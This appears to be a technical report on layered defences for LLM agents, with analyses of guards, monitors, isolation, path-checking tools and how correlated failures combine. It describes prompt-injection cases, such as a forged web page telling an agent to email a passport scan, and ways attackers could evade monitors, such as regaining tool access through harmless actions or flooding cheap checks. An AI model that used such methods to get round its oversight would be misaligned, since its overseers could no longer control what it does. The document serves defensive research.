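BEG, SAFE_Filter, AGT_COT, CTRL_FORK_3, CTRL_SEQ, AGT_ENS, CTRL_SEQ, SAFE_Trajectory, CTRL_SEQ, SEP

AGT_COT is step-by-step reasoning. The compiler would process the sequence as follows.

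| Symbol | What the compiler does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BEG | Starts with an empty stack | Empty |
| SAFE_Filter | Adds the filter | Filter |
| AGT_COT | Adds a reasoner | Filter, reasoner |
| CTRL_FORK_3 | Replaces the reasoner with a group of three copies | Filter, group of three |
| CTRL_SEQ | Links the filter to each reasoner | Group of three |
| AGT_ENS | Adds the ensemble | Group of three, ensemble |
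| CTRL_SEQ | Links each reasoner to the ensemble | Ensemble |
| SAFE_Trajectory | Adds the audit | Ensemble, audit |
| CTRL_SEQ | Links the ensemble to the audit | Audit |
| SEP | Ends the sequence | Audit |

The resulting workflow has six steps and seven links. Writing AGT_COT three times, followed by CTRL_PAR_3, would give the same workflow in twelve symbols instead of ten. Yue and colleagues count sequences that give the same workflow as one design and add up their probabilities.

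The position of a connecting symbol can change what a check protects. In the fragment SAFE_Filter, AGT_COT, AGT_REFINE, CTRL_SEQ, CTRL_SEQ, the first CTRL_SEQ links the reasoner (AGT_COT) to the step that polishes the draft (AGT_REFINE) and puts only the polishing step back on the stack. The second CTRL_SEQ then links the filter to the polishing step. If the compiler follows the published definition literally, the filter has no link to the reasoner, which presumably reads the original question, including any attack. The mistake is easy to miss because the filter comes first in the sequence.

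### What happened in the logged run

The run took 24.04 seconds and cost $0.0006. The three reasoners took 4.4, 3.7 and 4.4 seconds. All six steps would take about 11.7 seconds if the reasoners ran at the same time, and 19.8 seconds if every step ran one after another. The run took longer than both, so there is no evidence in the log that the parallel branches saved time. "Parallel" here means that the reasoners didn't read one another's answers.

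The reconstruction has the same steps as the log, but it lacks the link that let the audit read the filter's output. The published grammar seems unable to link the filter to both the reasoners and the audit, because CTRL_SEQ removes the filter from the stack after linking it once. The log uses older symbol names, so it may come from a version of AutoRAS with different rules.

The audit oddly advised changing an answer of D to D, and the software then combined five outputs into the final answer. The log doesn't list them, but they may be the outputs of the three reasoners, the ensemble and the audit. If the software used a majority vote, the audit had only one vote and could not have corrected a mistake that all three reasoners shared. A developer who wants the audit to decide has to use its output as the final answer, not just put it last in the chain.

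### With and without loops

AutoRAS runs a step only after all the steps that feed into it have finished. Two steps that wait for each other would never run, so the standard vocabulary has no symbol for a loop. Yue and colleagues tried adding one, CTRL_CYCLE, together with a step that alternates between reasoning and acting. On 153 multiple-choice questions, accuracy was unchanged both with and without attacks, but the cost rose by 64%. Loops are of little use on multiple-choice questions, so this is weak evidence about longer tasks.

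Removing the parallel symbols had a larger effect. When AutoRAS could build only chains, accuracy under attack fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. That is a difference of six questions, which could partly be chance.

Leaving out loops also guarantees that a workflow finishes. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) uses a loop-free workflow to review chatbots' answers about self-harm. A first agent labels each answer safe, unsafe or uncertain. Uncertain answers go to a second agent, which passes them to a risk or legal reviewer, and a person handles any that are still uncertain. No answer can return to an earlier reviewer, so each review ends after at most three steps.

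On 112 examples, the chain reached 88% accuracy, compared with 70% for a single agent, and sent an average of 0.2 cases to a person instead of 17.2. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from sending fewer cases to a person, because the scoring apparently counts those cases as errors. For a safety check, though, sending a hard case to a person can be the right result. The average number of unsafe answers labelled safe rose from 0.2 to 1.0, although this change is within the margin of error.

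### Order and feedback in SafeHarness

An agent that uses tools needs a loop because each result can affect its next action. Lin and colleagues give the order of the checks in SafeHarness each time the model proposes a tool call:

1. Correct saves a checkpoint if one is due.
2. Constrain checks whether the agent currently has the right to make the call.
3. Verify assesses whether the call is safe, using a judge model if necessary.
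4. The tool runs.
5. Inform filters the result, and the software adds the filtered text to what the model reads next.

Constrain comes before Verify so that the judge runs less often. If the two checks only allowed or blocked calls, swapping them would change how often the judge runs but not which calls get through, since every call has to pass both.

In SafeHarness, however, the order also affects recovery, because only Verify can diagnose an injection and trigger a rollback. Suppose the passport page makes the agent copy the scan to a shared folder and then try to email it, but the agent has already lost access to email. Constrain blocks the email, and the loop continues without a diagnosis. SafeHarness counts the block as a violation but doesn't restore the files, so the copy stays in the shared folder.

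The order of the last two steps also matters, because if the software filtered the page after adding it to the model's input, the model could already have followed the hidden instruction.

In the published loop, when the model replies without a tool call, the software returns the reply directly to the user. The pseudocode shows no check on this reply, although Lin and colleagues argue that their four layers leave no stage unprotected. If Inform missed the instruction on the passport page, the assistant could tell the user to email the scan themselves, and no layer would inspect that advice.

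Feedback links connect the layers, so an alert in one can make another stricter.

| Event | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|
| Inform marks text as untrusted | Verify must send the next call to the judge |
| Violations exceed 30% of recent actions | Verify must send every call to the judge |
| The judge finds a call unsafe | Constrain allows fewer kinds of tool |
| The judge diagnoses an injection | Correct restores a checkpoint, and Constrain allows fewer kinds of tool |
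| The agent takes five safe actions in a row | Constrain restores one tier of tools, and Verify returns to its normal level of scrutiny |

The 30% rule is for attacks that produce several weak signals. Blocked calls, detected injections, unsafe verdicts and suspicious changes to memory each count as violations. SafeHarness calculates the violation rate over the last twenty actions.

Lin and colleagues don't explain how the rate is calculated before the window is full. If the software divides by the number of actions so far, one violation among the first three actions gives a rate of 33% and triggers the rule. If it always divides by twenty, triggering the rule takes seven violations, but the simplest agent has only five steps. In a short task, the rule could therefore be very sensitive or hardly ever apply.

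Feedback can also make a false alarm worse. Suppose Inform wrongly flags a harmless manual. The judge then reviews the next call and wrongly finds it unsafe, so Constrain disables destructive tools. When the agent tries to delete some temporary files, Constrain blocks the call and SafeHarness records another violation. The recovery rule limits this by restoring access after five safe actions in a row, but an attacker can also regain access by having the agent take five harmless actions first.

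### A guard agent that chooses the checks

In S³, an outside guard agent chooses the checks during the run. Xiao and colleagues narrow the choice with three triggers:

- **Stage:** When the main agent reaches a stage, the software selects the safety skills for that stage.
- **Rules:** Simple conditions written in advance remove skills that seem unnecessary.
- **The guard's decision:** The guard agent looks at the information from that stage and decides which of the remaining skills to run.

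For example, when the passport page arrives, the stage trigger selects ParseData, the skill that compares a tool's result with the expected result. If no rule removes ParseData, the guard then decides whether to use it.

The rules reduced the number of times the guard ran per task from 25–37, depending on the type of risk, to 10–16. No attack succeeded with or without the rules. But the benchmark contains only six types of risk, so the result doesn't show how often the rules would remove a check needed to stop an unfamiliar attack.

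The experiment tests the guard's own choices even less. Xiao and colleagues gave the guard one skill per stage, so it only had to decide whether to run it. Choosing from a large library would be harder. An attacker could also write a page to convince the guard that no check is needed. A developer could prevent this by making the most important checks compulsory.

SafeHarness has fixed rules for how an alert in one layer affects the others. Xiao and colleagues describe no such rules for S³. S³ uses the same guard at every stage, and the guard might still have access to an earlier alert, depending on how much of its history the software keeps.

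### Isolation

In all these designs, the agent that chooses actions can still read text from a web page, so its safety depends on a check detecting any attack in that text. Isolation keeps the component that reads untrusted text apart from the one that chooses actions.

In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected several ways to limit how untrusted text affects an agent's tool calls. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent decides on its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. In the dual-model pattern, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's output under a label such as "document list". The first model sees only the label, which it can use to tell the software to show the output to the user.

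For the trip to Brazil, the planning model would ask the software to fetch the page, have the reading model extract the required documents, and display the result. The order to email a passport scan reaches only the reading model, which can't send email.

A fixed plan is less effective when the attacker can change the data it uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the scan to the address on the consulate's website, and the assistant finds a forged page. The plan is what the user wanted, but the thief has supplied the address. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) for this problem. Its planning model writes a short program from the user's request. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before a tool call, the software checks these records against a security policy. Here it could detect that the address came from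 a web page and that the policy doesn't allow the passport to be sent to that address, then block the call or ask the user.

Isolation makes the agent less flexible. If the consulate's page says that applicants must book an appointment first, a planning model that can't read the page won't add that step. The software could show it the page, but that would restore the connection that isolation removed. Asking the user to approve a new plan is safer but slower. Tasks such as repairing a program from its error messages are especially difficult to isolate, because nearly every step depends on text that the agent has just read. CaMeL also needs someone to write the security policies.

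Isolation protects actions better than answers. The reading model can still produce a false list of documents, and the planning model will display it without detecting the error. AutoRAS could put the two models in separate steps, but this wouldn't isolate them, because the links between working steps carry ordinary text and the published grammar has no symbol for passing on a value without revealing it.

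### Proving that a gate covers every path

Some protections depend on a workflow having no route around a check, and a developer can easily add such a route by accident. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for these routes before a workflow runs. It converts workflows built with any of four common agent libraries into graphs, with labels showing whether each step calls a model, uses a tool or asks a person.

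Suppose a developer wants a person to approve every email. The travel assistant's workflow requires approval when the recipient is new but sends "routine" messages directly. To check this, Agentproof removes every human step from the graph and then searches for a path from the start to the email function. Here it finds the path for routine messages and reports it. If it found none, every path to the email function in the original graph would pass through a human step.

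This proof covers all paths in the graph, including untested ones. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. But the search for unapproved paths is optional. By default, Agentproof only confirms that the workflow contains a human step somewhere, so it would accept the travel assistant despite the unapproved path.

The same method would work for other checks. In the AutoRAS fragment with the misplaced connection, removing the filter would leave a path from the question to the reasoner. Searching SafeHarness's loop in a similar way would reveal the unchecked path from the model to the user.

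Agentproof can also test rules about the order of events. One sample rule requires a human review after an email draft, but by the published definition, a workflow breaks it only by writing a second draft before the review. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops doesn't break the rule. Another sample rule requires approval after a deployment (the release of new software), when it is too late to prevent a bad one. The rule language can't directly express "do not deploy until someone approves", so the path search is a better test for approvals.

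Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on eighteen workflows they had written. It found structural faults in five, including an email assistant that drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no link to the step that sent them. Ten workflows had no human step. Because the researchers included faults on purpose, the test shows that Agentproof can find such faults but not how common they are in practice.

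A proof about the graph is also reliable only if the graph's labels are correct. For workflows built with LangGraph, one of the four libraries, Agentproof currently identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would misclassify a real approval step called "manager_review" as a model call and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, if a developer named an automated step "human_summary", Agentproof could accept it as human approval.

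The graph also can't show whether the person reads the email before approving it, or whether the email is safe to send. If an agent's tools all share one step, the graph doesn't show which tool the model will choose, so a developer would have to require approval for every call or give the risky tools their own step. Some libraries let a workflow add agents while it runs, and Agentproof would have to check the graph again to cover the new connections.

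## How do missed attacks, false alarms and costs add up?

Suppose the travel assistant has two checks, a filter that reads web pages and a tool guard that reviews emails. Each misses 20% of attacks and wrongly stops 5% of harmless tasks. How well they protect the passport together depends on how the software combines their results and on whether they make the same mistakes. These percentages are illustrative, as are all numbers below that don't come from a named study.

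### Either check may block, or both must agree

The filter has miss rate m₁ and false-alarm rate f₁, and the guard has m₂ and f₂. If either check can block a task by itself, an attack succeeds only when both miss it. This happens with probability m₁m₂ if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the guard. A harmless task gets through only if neither check raises an alarm, so if the false alarms are also independent, the pair blocks a share 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) of harmless tasks.

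If the software blocks a task only when both checks flag it, the pair misses 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) of attacks and blocks f₁f₂ of harmless tasks. The table applies these rules to independent checks that each miss 20% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless tasks.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 5% |
| Two checks, either may block | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two checks, both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |
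| Three checks, the majority decides | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Four checks, any may block | 0.16% | 18.5% |

Only a majority vote of three checks both misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms than a single check, and it costs three times as much. Requiring agreement also makes sense only if the checks can see the same attack. A filter that reads only web pages can't confirm a tool guard's alert about an email.

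False alarms also add up over the steps of a task. A guard that wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps will stop about 18% of harmless 20-step tasks. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives the general formula as 1 − (1 − α)^K, where K is the number of steps and α is the false-alarm rate per step. It argues that checking more steps separately increases detection mainly by allowing more false alarms. A trajectory audit can avoid this because it judges the steps together.

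Whether a second check is worth having depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 is an attack, adding the guard to the filter prevents 0.16 more attacks per 1,000 tasks but also stops about 47 more harmless tasks. That is roughly 300 extra false alarms for each extra attack prevented. This may be acceptable for keeping a passport from a thief if each alarm only means asking the user a question, but it's too many for preventing a wrong quiz answer.

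### When checks miss the same attacks

Checks are often not independent because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and both checks catch them all, while the other half are subtle and each check independently misses 40% of them. Each check misses 20% of attacks overall, but 8% get past both, twice the 4% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

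The general formula for two checks that inspect the same input is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. To derive it, record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The covariance of the two records is P(both miss) − m₁m₂, and their standard deviations are √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)). Since r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, rearranging gives the formula.

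If two checks each miss 20% of attacks and the correlation between their misses is r = 0.5, then 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of attacks get past both. The second check catches 40% of the attacks that the first misses, compared with 80% if their misses were independent. At r = 1, it catches none of them.

The same formula applies to false alarms, where correlation helps. With r = 0.5, two checks that each stop 5% of harmless tasks together stop 7.4%, compared with 9.75% if they were independent. If misses and false alarms are both correlated at 0.5, the second check prevents half as many additional attacks and adds half as many false alarms as an independent check would, so it still adds about 300 false alarms per attack prevented. If only the misses are correlated, the ratio doubles to about 600.

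Software engineers met this problem long before language models, when they tried having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers worked separately but found the same parts of the task difficult.

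### Do guardrails fail together?

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared seven monitors that check users' requests. Four were guard classifiers, and three read the internal activity of the protected model, Gemma-4-31B. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and tested pairs of monitors on 344 that the model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly.

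In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent, but by at most 23 requests. These results probably understate the overlap in a wider mix of attacks, because Karne's selection had already removed many of the easy ones.

Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary messages. Pairs that blocked a message if either monitor flagged it had false-alarm rates of 1.5% to 1.9%. The best pair let 108 of the 344 requests through, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But when Karne relaxed that monitor's threshold to match the pair's false-alarm rate, it let only 116 through. Most of the apparent benefit of a second monitor therefore came from accepting more false alarms. When the total false-alarm rate had to stay at 1%, no such pair beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together did worse.

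The protected model's own refusals are another layer of defence, and they overlap with what the guards flag. Among softly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those the model would have refused anyway but only 4% of those the model answered. A guard's recall on a list of harmful requests can therefore greatly overstate the protection it adds to a model that already refuses some of them.

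*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 100 harmful requests and a search that adapted its wording to each safeguard. One safeguard, a guard classifier, stopped nearly everything. For each pair of the other six, the correlation between which requests got past one and which got past the other was 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this overlap seems to come from some requests being easier than others to get past the model itself, rather than from blind spots the safeguards share, because two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62.

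When the six weaker safeguards were attacked as a stack, 57% of attempts succeeded. If the stack had let through only the requests that beat all six separately, the figure would have been 47%. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives about 14%, which is far too low, partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. For the same reason, developers should avoid multiplying published attack success rates to estimate how well a stack will work.

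The full stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts. When the safeguards ran separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. Independent refusals would have brought that to 81%, so their false alarms overlapped. But the stack refused another 23 of the 100 prompts, none of which any safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects everything that runs after them. The formulas assume that each check behaves the same alongside other checks as it does alone. That may not hold for a workflow with a step like SAFE_Filter, which rewrites the text.

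Both studies tested harmful requests from users. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) comes closer to an agent workflow because it checks a research agent's input, plan and output separately. With GPT-4o, the input, plan and output checks missed 45%, 10% and 41% of unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 8%, 17% and 4% of safe ones. If any check could stop a run and their errors were independent, the three checks together would miss 1.8% of attacks and stop 27% of harmless requests. But in a comparison of guard models, the system with GPT-4o as its guard had a defence success rate of 54% and refused 3.7% of harmless requests.

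Correlation between the checks can't explain this gap. When any check can block a run, the group misses no more attacks than the check that misses the fewest, and it raises at least as many false alarms as the check that raises the most. This system should therefore have missed at most 10% of attacks and had a false alarm rate of at least 17%. Either the separate rates describe different inputs from the overall ones, or a flag doesn't always stop the run, and in both cases the separate rates are a poor guide to the overall ones.

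In Yang's test of AgentTrust, which checks agents' actions, the rules and the model judge combined missed one dangerous action. Based on their separate miss rates, 0.4 would be expected if the misses were independent, but one action is too few to show whether they are correlated. The rules raised about four false alarms, the judge about six and the combination about nine, so the false alarms hardly overlapped. Similarly, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search security logs, and in one comparison only 1 of 37 distinct false alarms came from more than one model.

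None of these studies measured whether a filter, a tool guard and a trajectory audit miss the same prompt injections. To find out, a developer would have to record every check's result on the same attacked runs, even after another check had caught the attack. Until someone does this, a figure like the 4% in the table is a best guess for attacks that vary little in difficulty, and is probably too low for attacks that vary more.

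### Counting votes

Suppose three agents vote on whether the assistant should send the passport, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, and all three with probability 0.8%. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one agent. With five agents, the majority's error rate falls to 5.8%.

One compromised agent makes the vote of three less reliable than a single honest agent. If it always votes to send the passport, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens 36% of the time. If three of six agents are compromised, as in the debate test in *AutoRAS*, the honest agents can't win. They tie the vote 51% of the time, when all three are right, and lose it otherwise.

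Honest agents can also share an error. Suppose they have all learned a false rule that makes them all answer 10% of questions wrongly, and each also makes independent mistakes on the rest, for an overall error rate of 20%. A majority vote of three agents is then wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding more agents cannot bring this below 10%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that the models share errors. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

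Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes,

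n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.2 votes, and even an endless supply of similar judges would give only 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. In a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right 94% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous to people too, but the simulation allowed for differences in difficulty, and these differences explained little of the gap.

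Correlated voters can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to label products in online shops and calculated that they were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among programs written by twelve models. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if their failures had been independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

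Using different models thus seems to help somewhat, but hiding the conversation that produced the work can also make a checker more independent. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a verifier using the same model that wrote a program, but without access to that conversation, found more planted faults than the author model's own tests did. It also found more than a verifier from another company. A fresh context requires little more than a new prompt, so it makes sense to try that before paying for a second provider.

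Classical fault-tolerant systems can guarantee agreement if fewer than a third of their participants are faulty. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), this guarantee doesn't carry over to language-model agents, because it depends on participants behaving in predictable and verifiable ways. However, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents exceeded the classical limit on school maths problems, keeping their consensus even when 86% of them were malicious. Counting votes couldn't produce that result, so the agents must have used something else, perhaps the quality of each other's working. Agents deciding whether an email is safe to send may have nothing similar to check.

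### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap check on every text and an expensive check only on the texts that the cheap one forwards. If the cheap check costs 1 unit and forwards 10% of texts, and the expensive check costs 20 units, the average cost per text is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units, compared with 21 for running both checks every time.

The heavier check never receives an attack that the lightweight one clears. If the lightweight check forwards 90% of attacks and the heavier check catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, which is less than the heavier check would catch if it ran on every input. This is in effect the both-must-agree rule, with fewer false alarms and more misses. SafeHarness's filter works this way in its default mode.

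A developer therefore needs to know what share of attacks the first check forwards, and an attacker can change that share by wording the attack differently. In *False Floors* (2026), one model flagged at least 99% of the attacks written with three templates but only 6.7% of those written with the most successful template. A cascade that used this model as its first check could catch at most 6.7% of the attacks written with that template, however good its second check was.

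*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a router to forward texts to a larger guard when a small guard is likely to misclassify them, rather than when they look suspicious. This can catch some attacks that the small guard would have cleared, but the larger guard never checks attacks that the router classifies as easy.

Developers can measure how often the cheap check misses attacks, and what kinds it misses, by sending a random sample of the texts it clears to the costly check. Sampling 5% of them would raise the average cost in the example from 3 to 3.9, and most of the missed attacks would still get through. For actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing a passport, it's safer to run the costly check every time.

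An attacker can also erase the savings by filling web pages with phrases that the cheap check flags as suspicious. The check then forwards everything, and the cost returns to 21.

### Delay

The delays of chained checks add up, while parallel checks take as long as the slowest one, plus any time needed to merge their verdicts. If three checks take 0.5, 1 and 3 seconds, a chain takes 4.5 seconds and parallel branches take 3 seconds before merging. Parallel branches always run all three checks, whereas a chain can stop as soon as one blocks. Stopping early saves little if most tasks are harmless, because a harmless task usually has to pass every check.

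Running more checks in parallel also makes it more likely that a slow reply will delay the task. If each of four checks independently takes unusually long 5% of the time, 18.5% of tasks will have to wait for at least one slow check. A check that needs another check's output, such as a judge that reads filtered text, can't run in parallel with it.

In a cascade, the average delay can be short even when some texts wait much longer. If the fast mode of Ant Group's guard forwarded 10% of texts to the mode that writes an explanation, the average delay would be about 0.4 seconds, but the forwarded texts would each wait more than 3.6 seconds.

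These delays recur at every step of an agent's loop, so a guard that takes one second adds 20 seconds to a task with 20 tool calls. The software can hide some of this delay by letting the agent read or plan while the guard runs, as long as it holds the email until the guard finishes.

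## What does each layer contribute in hand-built defences?

The overall result of a defence with six checks can't show what each check adds, because one check may be stopping attacks that another would have stopped anyway. Researchers try to isolate each check's contribution with ablations, which are experiments that remove or add a component and measure what changes. The contribution they measure for a check depends on which other checks are running.

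### Three ways to give credit

Suppose 60% of attacks on the travel assistant succeed with no filter, 20% succeed with either of two filters alone, and 15% succeed with both.

Adding one filter to the unprotected assistant lowers attack success by 40 points. Removing one filter from the pair raises it by only 5. The third method averages each filter's effect over every order of installing the filters. Each filter comes first in one order, where it reduces attack success by 40 points, and second in the other, where it reduces it by 5, so its average contribution is 22.5 points.

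This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*. It comes from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For n checks, the credit of check i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

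where v(S) is the drop in attack success that a set of checks S achieves, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The two filters together lower attack success by 45 points. Their Shapley values, 22.5 each, add up to that total, while the first method's figures add up to 80 and the second's to only 10. But 22.5 doesn't correspond to any decision the developer faces. A developer choosing a first filter needs to know that it lowers attack success by 40 points on its own, and one deciding whether to drop one of the two needs to know that this would raise attack success by 5 points.

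The Shapley value also doesn't show whether two components nearly duplicate each other or only work together. Suppose one component only marks suspicious text and another only blocks marked text. Attack success stays at 60% with either alone and falls to 15% with both. Adding one alone does not change attack success, removing one from the pair raises it by 45 points, and the Shapley value of each is again 22.5, as it was for the two near-duplicates.

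Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of checks, and n checks have 2ⁿ combinations. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) covers all 16 combinations of four agent modules, and *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five. Both studies tested general parts of agents, not safety checks. The second found 183 violations of diminishing returns, the pattern in which a component helps a larger set no more than a smaller one. The marking and blocking steps also violate this pattern. A developer who always adds whichever component helps most next would never start with either step.

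*MAS-Guard* (2026) includes an ablation of safety layers in multi-agent systems. A guard on each agent lowered overall attack success from 27.1% to 7.8%, while rule-based checks on routing, format and permissions, used alone, lowered it only to 26.4%. Adding model-based checks on message topics to the agent guards brought it down to 5.1%. The topic checks account for only 2.7 points of the reduction because the guards had already stopped most attacks. On the ACIArena test collection, the topic checks cut attack success from 23.8% to 12.0%.

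An ablation can also change too much at once. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compares a model with no defence, one with refusals, one with budget controls, and one with both plus two further controls. The first three versions clearly separate the effects of refusals and budget controls, but the fourth can't isolate their combined effect because the two further controls may account for some of the difference.

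### Six checks, one at a time

Xiao and colleagues tested the S³ checks on their own Multi-Stage Risk Benchmark. It contains 675 task instances for a simulated household agent and covers fire and electrical hazards, physical hazards and property damage. Each hazardous task is paired with a harmless one that involves similar actions. For example, putting a credit card in the microwave is paired with putting a pizza in it, and inserting a key into a socket is paired with inserting a phone charger.

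The main experiment used the same paired chores and six risks as the recovery comparison. The injected instructions came in three wordings. The first just added the hazardous chore, the second told the agent to ignore the earlier instruction, and the third gave an excuse, such as testing the quality of the credit card. The paper calls the second wording "adaptive", but nobody tuned it against a defence.

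The guard agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first with one check at a time and then with all six, and recovery was always available. LC-GuardRail is an input filter based on LangChain's guardrails, and AgentSpec* is a version of AgentSpec that reviews plans against plain-language rules. In a separate test, the converted skills gave a different verdict from the original defences on at most 5.9% of hazardous inputs and on none of the harmless ones.

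The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Direct injection | Memory poisoning | Planning backdoor | Wrong tool call | Accident during execution | Injection in a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 57.8 | 95.6 | 54.8 |
| LC-GuardRail (input) | 39.3 | 100 | 100 | 64.4 | 95.6 | 56.3 |
| A-MemGuard (memory) | 100 | 0 | 98.5 | 55.6 | 88.9 | 51.1 |
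| AgentSpec* (plan) | 8.9 | 0 | 3.0 | 51.1 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| AgentSpec (tool call) | 2.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 97.8 | 1.5 |
| AIR (after execution) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| ParseData (tool result) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.8 | 95.6 | 0 |
| All six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LlamaFirewall | 58.5 | 60.0 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 95.6 | 25.9 |
| SafeHarness | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 91.1 | 3.7 |

Some checks work only at their own stage. ParseData cut the success rate of injections in tool results from 54.8% to 0% but left that of direct injections at 100%, because it doesn't process the user's request. Accidents during execution, which the paper calls environment perturbation, got past every individual check except AIR at least 88% of the time.

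Small differences in the table mean little, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The percentages are consistent with 135 tasks for each of the four attacks and 45 for each of the two accidents, so a single wrong tool call changes that rate by 2.2 percentage points. With ParseData, wrong tool calls succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, but in only 51.1% when the researchers repeated the test with a weaker guard model. ParseData raised an alarm in fewer than 10% of these tasks both times, so it can hardly have caused the gap of twelve tasks.

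Other checks overlap a lot. Four of them each stop all memory poisoning when used alone, so scoring each one alone gives them 400 points in total for a problem worth 100. If every combination that includes at least one of the four also stops all the attacks, removing any one from the full set would let no attacks through, and each would score 0. The Shapley value would be 25 points each, since the first of the four that a developer installs gets all 100 points and each is equally likely to be first. For accidents during execution, all three methods would give AIR nearly all the points, unless the other checks work better together than separately.

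AIR alone kept attack success at or below 2.2% for all six risks, so adding the other five checks could lower attack success by at most 2.2 points. This is surprising because AIR runs only after a tool has acted. Repairs seem to count as prevention, as they do for spilled water, but the benchmark also includes tasks such as breaking a laptop, and the researchers don't explain how AIR would undo that. The result may depend on how the simulator represents damage.

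### Low attack success and unfinished chores

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Xiao and colleagues also report safe completion, which requires the agent to both resist the attack and finish the harmless task. The two measures give very different results.

| Risk | AgentSpec, attack success | AgentSpec, safe completion | AIR, attack success | AIR, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
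| Direct injection | 2.2% | 88.1% | 1.5% | 68.9% |
| Memory poisoning | 0% | 89.6% | 0% | 76.3% |
| Planning backdoor | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 96.3% |
| Wrong tool call | 2.2% | 97.8% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Accident during execution | 97.8% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Injection in a tool result | 1.5% | 79.3% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

With AgentSpec, injections in tool results succeeded in 1.5% of tasks, and the agent safely finished 79.3%. In the remaining 19.2%, no harm occurred but the chore stayed undone. An injection that says to ignore the earlier instruction can make the agent drop the chore from its plan. AgentSpec then blocks the hazardous call but doesn't restore the chore. A check on the tool result would remove the injection before the agent planned, and with ParseData the agent safely finished every task of this kind.

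AIR's 4.4% for wrong tool calls probably has a different cause. By the time AIR acts, the hazardous call has already replaced the one the agent chose, and cleaning up afterwards doesn't carry out the original call.

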